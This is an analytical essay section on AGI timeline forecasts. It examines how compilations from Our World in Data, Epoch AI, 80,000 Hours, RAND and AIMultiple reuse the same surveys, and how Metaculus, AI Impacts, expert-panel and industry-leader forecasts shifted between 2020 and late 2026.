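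## How much of the agreement comes from reusing the same forecasts?

The main compilations agree that AGI could plausibly arrive within a few decades, and the newer ones agree that forecasts have moved earlier. The compilations share many forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had gathered different ones. The table shows which of six recurring sources each of five compilations includes, and when the forecasters gave their answers.

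| Compilation | AI Impacts surveys | Metaculus | Cotra | Samotsvety | 2022 superforecasters | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data, February 2023 | Summer 2022 | November 2022 | 2020 and 2022 | – | – | – |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 | Summer 2022 | October 2022 | 2020 and 2022 | January 2023 | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours, revised February 2026 | October 2023 | January 2025 in the table, February 2026 in the text | – | January 2023 | October 2022 | January 2025 |
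| Sarma and colleagues (RAND), early 2026 | October 2023, compared with 2016 and 2022 | Early 2026 | 2020 and 2022 | January 2023 | October 2022, but no AGI date | October 2024 to January 2026 |
| Dilmegani (AIMultiple), November 2026 | 2016, 2022 and October 2023 | August 2026 | 2022 | January 2023, labelled January 2026 | – | 2024 to October 2026 |

The AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus appear in all five compilations, and Cotra and Samotsvety each appear in four. The entries in the AI Impacts column all come from three rounds of one survey, and those in the Samotsvety column all come from eight people's answers in January 2023.

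Each compilation also has sources that most of the others lack, but the forecasts with the latest dates rarely appear in more than one. Of the three outside-view models in Epoch AI's review, only Davidson's also appears in RAND's appendix and, briefly, at the end of Our World in Data's article.

The overlap takes three forms: compilers use the same data, forecasters read one another's forecasts, and compilers cite earlier compilations.

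### The same data under different dates

Reused data can be hard to recognise because reports don't always give the same date for the same survey. Epoch AI and Dilmegani give 2059 as the median date from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data cleaning, and RAND uses that figure. Our World in Data gives 2061 because it used individual respondents' dates instead of a combined curve. The 2016 survey also gave 2061. A reader who saw these three dates in different places could easily think that three separate surveys agreed.

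Reviews also give two different dates for Samotsvety's forecast. Dilmegani gives the team's own average, 2041, while RAND gives 2043, the date from Epoch AI's fitted curves. 80,000 Hours reports a 28% chance by 2030, which also matches Epoch AI's curves rather than the 31% that Yagudin and colleagues published.

The Metaculus forecasts in the two 2023 compilations are nearly identical. They come from consecutive months, and the later one has only one more forecaster.

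Dilmegani's page counts the three AI Impacts rounds as three of its 11 surveys. Together they had 3,868 participants, nearly two thirds of the page's total of just over 6,000. The page also describes a 2025 report from MIT that gives a 50% chance of several milestones by 2028 and predicts that machines will surpass people at all economically valuable tasks by around 2047. Both dates, and much of the wording, match the summary of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The report is probably the same survey, though the page presents it as a separate forecast.

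### Forecasters who read one another

Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that cited Cotra's 2022 update, the Metaculus forecasts, the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's table of probabilities when explaining its forecast. The team suggested that, without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question closely.

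So at least one team knew the forecasts in the first three columns of the table when it made its own. Karnofsky's table also included the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Researchers' answers to that survey could therefore have slightly influenced the superforecasters' date that 80,000 Hours published in 2025.

Forecasters can read other forecasts without copying them. When the tournament's forecasts closed, the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, while the Metaculus median for its general AI question was 2040. The superforecasters might have given an even later date if nobody had read the other forecasts, but there is no way to tell.

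Samotsvety adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, and some members gave substantial weight to reasoning like Davidson's. Most members had at least skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI, which the team discussed over several weekly meetings. The team also discussed whether it was hearing a biased selection of arguments.

None of this is bad forecasting. Someone who ignored Cotra's report would have known less about the subject.

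### Compilations that cite compilations

Sarma and colleagues cite 80,000 Hours for the fall in the Metaculus forecast and for the claim that other prediction markets show similar trends. But the 80,000 Hours review doesn't cover any other prediction market. Its other forecasters are the tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety.

They also cite the 80,000 Hours review as one of three sources, with the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus, when they rate the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal. But the review draws largely on the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus, along with company leaders and Samotsvety. They therefore count two of their sources twice in a rating that partly depends on how independent the sources are.

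A compiler who relies on an earlier compilation also inherits its choices. Dilmegani cites Our World in Data's article for the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, instead of the survey itself. Our World in Data chose the survey's date for 99% of human tasks, 2068, and Dilmegani repeats it without mentioning that the survey also asked about 50% and 90%.

### How much are five correlated forecasts worth?

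Suppose five forecasters each estimate the date of AGI, and each typically misses by 10 years (the standard deviation). If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too early and others too late, so the errors partly cancel. The average of the five then typically misses by 10/√5, or about 4.5 years.

Now suppose that half of each forecaster's variance comes from a report that all five have read. If the report is too optimistic, it makes all five dates too early, and averaging can't remove that error. Averaging reduces only the other half of the variance:

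50 + 50/5 = 60

The typical error is now √60, or about 7.7 years. Two independent forecasters would do better, with a typical error of 7.1 years. Adding more forecasters who have read the report would help very little, because the error they share keeps the typical error from falling below 7.1 years.

In this example, the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5. With a correlation of only 0.2, the five would still be worth fewer than three independent forecasters. If all five repeated the same survey, they would be worth one. Nobody can yet measure the real correlation between errors in AGI forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived.

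### Are RAND's methods independent?

RAND's first key finding is that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues add that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal".

Agreement between forecasting methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. If forecasts moved at random and were equally likely to become earlier or later, three independent methods would all move earlier one time in eight. That chance would rise to one in four if two of the methods always moved together, and to one in two if all three did.

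Surveys and Metaculus seem to be the most independent sources. The surveys draw on thousands of published researchers, while Metaculus relies on volunteers who follow forecasting questions, and their forecasts moved at different times. According to Our World in Data, the Metaculus date fell from 2058 in March 2022 to 2040 in July. AI Impacts ran its survey between June and August of that year, and the researchers' forecast date was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Their date moved substantially only in the 2023 round, so they don't seem to have been following Metaculus.

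Both groups were still reacting to related news. The Metaculus date moved earlier after AI breakthroughs in the spring of 2022, and the researchers' date moved earlier after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both groups were right to move if progress in language models is a good guide to AGI. Sceptics such as LeCun argue that it's a poor guide, in which case both could be wrong for the same reason.

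The models are less independent. Sarma and colleagues base the shift they report mainly on Cotra's 2022 update and on Crox's newer data for Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's. Epoch AI's Direct Approach doesn't use Cotra's anchors, but it uses much the same method to project when developers could afford the computation.

Some measurements in these models, such as estimates of how much computation developers used to train past systems, don't depend on opinions about AGI. But forecasters can get a date for AGI from these measurements only by assuming how much computation AGI needs.

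The same people and organisations also appear under several of RAND's headings. Epoch AI provides data on computation for the section on trends, the Direct Approach for the section on models, and the review from which RAND takes Samotsvety's figures. Eli Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 update and co-wrote a 2025 forecast that RAND cites in its section on trends. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters whose work the report assesses, for feedback on it. Consulting them makes sense because they know the models well.

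Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They recommend building competing models to find out whether the apparent agreement comes from shared blind spots, and acknowledge that company forecasts and investment reinforce each other. These warnings fit the evidence better than the word "independent" does. The shifts in surveys and on Metaculus are partly separate signals, but the models add much less than a third independent method would.

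### How old is the evidence?

In early 2023, Our World in Data and Epoch AI were using an AI Impacts survey that was about six months old. When 80,000 Hours revised its review in February 2026, it used a later AI Impacts survey that was 28 months old and superforecasters' answers that were more than three years old. By Dilmegani's update in November 2026, that same survey was 37 months old and Samotsvety's forecast was almost four years old. The newest compilations therefore combine forecasts that are several years old with Metaculus figures that are only a few months old.

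Compilers didn't have much choice about the researchers while AI Impacts' 2024 results were unpublished, though Dilmegani has since added a 2026 expert panel.

An old survey can still be a good record of what people thought at the time, but comparing it with a current forecast can mislead readers. In February 2026, the Metaculus median was 2033, 27 years earlier than the superforecasters' 2060. On the day the superforecasters finished, the gap was only 20 years. The other seven years come from later changes on Metaculus, and nobody asked the same superforecasters whether they had changed their minds too.

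A column showing when forecasters gave their answers would make such comparisons easier to judge, though it would help in different ways:

- **Our World in Data:** Readers would see that every forecast on the chart predates the release of ChatGPT, although the article came out afterwards. They would also see that two of the three surveys date from 2018 and 2019.
- **Epoch AI:** Readers would see that only one of the five judgments, Samotsvety's, came after ChatGPT. The summary table gives a date for the AI Impacts survey but not for the other four.
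- **80,000 Hours:** The table already has a date beside each group, so careful readers can tell that the groups answered up to 27 months apart. A separate column would make this more obvious.
- **RAND:** Readers would see "October 2023" beside the surveys' 2047, for which the report cites a 2025 paper, and "early 2026" beside Metaculus's 2033.
- **AIMultiple:** Checking the date of each forecast against its source would have exposed the wrong year for Samotsvety. It would also have corrected the first AI Impacts survey, which the page places in May 2017 instead of 2016.

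The column should give months as well as years, because the evidence can change during a survey. The 2026 expert panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May, including some about METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, METR added a new model to those measurements on 8 May, probably after some panelists had answered.

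## Have the compiled forecasts kept getting shorter?

AGI forecasts became much shorter between 2020 and 2023 but haven't shortened steadily since. The median on the Metaculus general AI question, the best-documented series, was about 2033 in March 2023 and February 2033 in early September 2026. In between, it moved about three years earlier and then back. Timelines in the AI Impacts surveys had one large drop, in 2023, and the newest expert panel has given an AGI date only once.

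A fair test compares each source only with its own earlier answers to the same question. Comparing superforecasters from 2022 with company leaders from 2026 would make timelines appear decades shorter even if nobody in either group had changed their mind.

### Dates and waiting times

A forecast can get shorter because the date moves earlier or because time passes. If someone forecasts AGI for 2040 in both 2022 and 2026, the wait falls from 18 years to 14 without any change of opinion. The graph in the 80,000 Hours review shows waiting times, which fell from 50 years to five over four years. The passage of time accounts for only four of those 45 years, so nearly all of the drop comes from earlier forecast dates.

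The choice between graphing forecast dates and graphing waiting times matters more for recent, smaller changes. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that the Metaculus median was July 2031 at the start of 2025, six and a half years away. A mid-March 2026 copy of the question on Longterm Wiki has a median of September 2032, also six and a half years away. The median date had moved 14 months later in 14 months, so a graph of waiting times would show no change.

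Forecasters who learn nothing else should also give slightly later dates as each year passes without AGI. Suppose they gave it a 10% chance of arriving in 2025. After that year, they have to spread the 10% over later years, and their new median is the date at which the old curve reached 55% (10% plus half of the remaining 90%). The Metaculus curve from early 2025 reached 50% in April 2030 and 75% in April 2038. A straight line between those points reaches 55% in late 2031, about 19 months after the old median. The real curve is probably steeper near the median, which would make the shift smaller, perhaps a year. So a median that stays at the same date for a year is mild evidence that forecasters now expect faster progress than they did before.

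*Forecasting AGI*, the 2025 survey of prediction markets, suggests that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, it may be harder to build than expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on regulation or a pause.

### The Metaculus question since 2020

| Time of forecast | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | about 50 |
| March 2022 | 2058 | 36 |
| July 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
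| March 2023 | about 2033 | about 10 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| February 2025 | March 2030 | 5 |
| Late April 2025 | November 2032 | 7.5 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.5 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 8 |
| Late February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| August 2026 | 2033 | about 7 |
| Early September 2026 | February 2033 | 6.5 |

Nearly all of the fall happened before spring 2023. Since then, every forecast in the table has been between March 2030 and November 2033.

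The group of forecasters also grew from 314 people in October 2022 to about 1,900 in 2026, so some of the movement may come from new participants rather than from people changing their minds.

An undated Metaculus listing from some time after mid-May 2026 has a median of 8 November 2030, which doesn't fit the last two rows. All three figures could be right, because the median moved by more than two and a half years between February and April 2025. It has moved earlier since January 2026, by three years if the listing is the most recent of the three figures, or by nine months if the September figure is.

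Metaculus forecasters have changed their estimates of how late AGI might arrive much more than their estimates of how early it might arrive. Between early 2025 and late October 2025, the 25% date moved two years later, to October 2028, while the 75% date moved seven years later, from April 2038 to June 2045. In the undated 2026 listing, the 25% date is about half a year earlier than in October 2025, and the 75% date is almost nine years earlier.

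### Why did the dates move later in 2025?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, begins his explanation with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's first ones, o1 and o3, were much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. Many people hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would make AI better at other kinds of work too, but the models didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timelines, because it ruled out one route to very fast progress.

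Two further reasons concern computing power. Wiblin reports that over two thirds of the improvement came from giving models more time to think. Going from no thinking time to one minute was feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to extend that to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary use. The training was also inefficient, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that this training might be a millionth as efficient per unit of computation as training a model to predict text.

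Some older doubts also got more attention. AI systems don't learn on the job as a new employee does, and impressive demonstrations had changed most workplaces very little. Automating software engineering might not speed up AI research much, because the research includes other kinds of work and improvements become harder to find. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, left the growing difficulty of finding improvements out of its first model. Adding it moved the forecast dates one to two years later.

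These reasons fit the mood in the AI industry better than they fit the Metaculus figures. Wiblin says that opinion turned in the second half of 2025. But the Metaculus median moved 28 months later between the start of 2025 and January 2026, and 16 of those months had been added by late April 2025, when the median was November 2032, according to the think tank AEI. More than half of the change therefore came before most of the disappointments that Wiblin describes.

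Part of the change could also be due to a year passing without AGI. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timelines partly because he didn't see the unusually fast progress in 2025 that he had thought was quite plausible. He concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a large breakthrough.

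Wiblin isn't confident in his explanation either. AI companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until the gains shrank and then found another, so the limits of reasoning models didn't necessarily mean progress would slow.

### Shorter again in 2026

The mood changed again just as Wiblin was finishing his research. In a follow-up recorded in July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he attributes this mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers found they could leave to work alone on substantial projects. Many people had considered models' inability to learn from experience a major obstacle, and he knew of no progress on it. Larger training runs and more reinforcement learning seemed to have made each step reliable enough for the model to complete long tasks.

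Wiblin also partly withdrew his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research had found that AI could complete METR's coding tasks for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Wiblin warns that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

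Between January and July, he moved each of his dates for the full automation of AI research about a year earlier. In January, he would have been shocked to see it in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. This compares the same person's views of the same event, although that event is not AGI. In July, he still thought automation might take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remained bad at messy work such as running a shop.

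The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, but this didn't change his forecast because he had expected it. In any of these series, fast progress should shorten a forecast only if it is faster than the forecaster expected.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also lengthened and then shortened. Its revised *AI 2027* model gave later dates, but in April 2026 the project moved its dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, partly because coding had progressed faster than its forecasters expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly since April.

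The August comparison is harder to interpret because the method had changed. The earlier model relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it was unclear what length would amount to fully automated coding. The forecasters now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how quickly this gain doubles and project it to the level they expect from an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues also added a method based on AI companies' revenue.

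### Three rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts kept its survey questions almost the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the results are the best evidence of how researchers' views have changed. The table gives the median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Round | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | late 2130s | about 120 |
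| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. That change is too small to interpret, since corrections to the code and data moved the 2022 figure from 2059 to 2060. The wait for HLMI fell by seven years, almost entirely because six years had passed. The FAOL date moved later by more than 25 years. Comparing these two rounds in the summer of 2022 would have shown no general trend towards earlier dates.

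In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' question wording strongly affects the dates in each round, but Grace and colleagues kept it nearly the same, so it can't easily explain the changes between rounds. Researchers also gave earlier dates for most of the specific tasks in the survey, which suggests a broad change of opinion.

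The groups of respondents weren't quite the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the first two rounds surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round expanded the pool to six venues. The new respondents may have had different views, so the 13 years don't measure exactly how far the original group's opinion moved.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't belong in this series, because it defined HLMI differently and reworded many of the other questions.

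AI Impacts has since released results from a fourth round, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd cites the researchers' median date for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date. One early result doesn't show that the researchers' AGI dates are wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts made before 2025. AIMultiple's page, as updated in November 2026, still ended its AI Impacts series with the 2023 round.

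### An expert panel with one AGI date

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to track how opinions change. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026, included a two-part question about AGI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* explains that panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen if it did.

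The definition required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote in the same post sets a harder standard for AGI, which is beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A compiler who copied the footnote would therefore misdescribe what the panel forecast.

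The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a 50% date of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is later than 2050, where their conditional curve reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). A straight line between their 50% date (2050) and their 75% date (2065) puts it at about 2057. This is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

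The panel has no earlier AGI date to compare with these. The eighth wave repeated only one question from the first, about AI's effect on society. *Introducing LEAP* describes an early question that asked panelists to predict which of several scenarios the panel would later consider closest to the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid-progress scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. The tenth wave, covered in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction under different rates of AI progress, but not about an AGI date.

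The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast for the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

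The comparison is unusually good because it follows the same people, but it doesn't measure AGI timelines. Someone might now expect larger effects by 2040 because they think AGI will come sooner, or because they think even AI short of AGI will matter more. The average also combines many changes in opposite directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

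The superforecasters' 2047 is 13 years earlier than the 2060 that superforecasters gave for "advanced AI" in the 2022 tournament, but the two dates aren't directly comparable. The tournament asked simply when such a system would arrive, whereas the 2047 is conditional. Converting it would add about seven years if the superforecasters' curve has the same shape as the experts', leaving a fall of about six years. The definition also changed, from passing four tests to outperforming most professionals. The new one is probably harder to meet, so superforecasters' views could have changed by more than six years, but the two surveys don't provide enough information to measure the change.

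### Hassabis and Legg in late 2026

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the forecast as two to three years and says he defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. This test is far more demanding than any of the four on Metaculus.

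Both outlets present the statement as a shortened or narrowed forecast. Wiblin reports that in early 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. The range became narrower, but its midpoint stayed in the first half of 2029. The wait got shorter after early 2025 mostly because time passed, though Hassabis may have given later dates in between.

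On 25 November 2026, according to the news site Digg, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is much easier than rediscovering general relativity. His median is earlier than the dates given by his co-founder Hassabis, but their different definitions may explain part of the gap. Legg's date has been stable since 2011, when he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

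Some well-known sceptics have shortened their forecasts more. Wiblin cites an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner about Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who used to think that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if possible at all. By 2025, both thought it was probably about ten years away.
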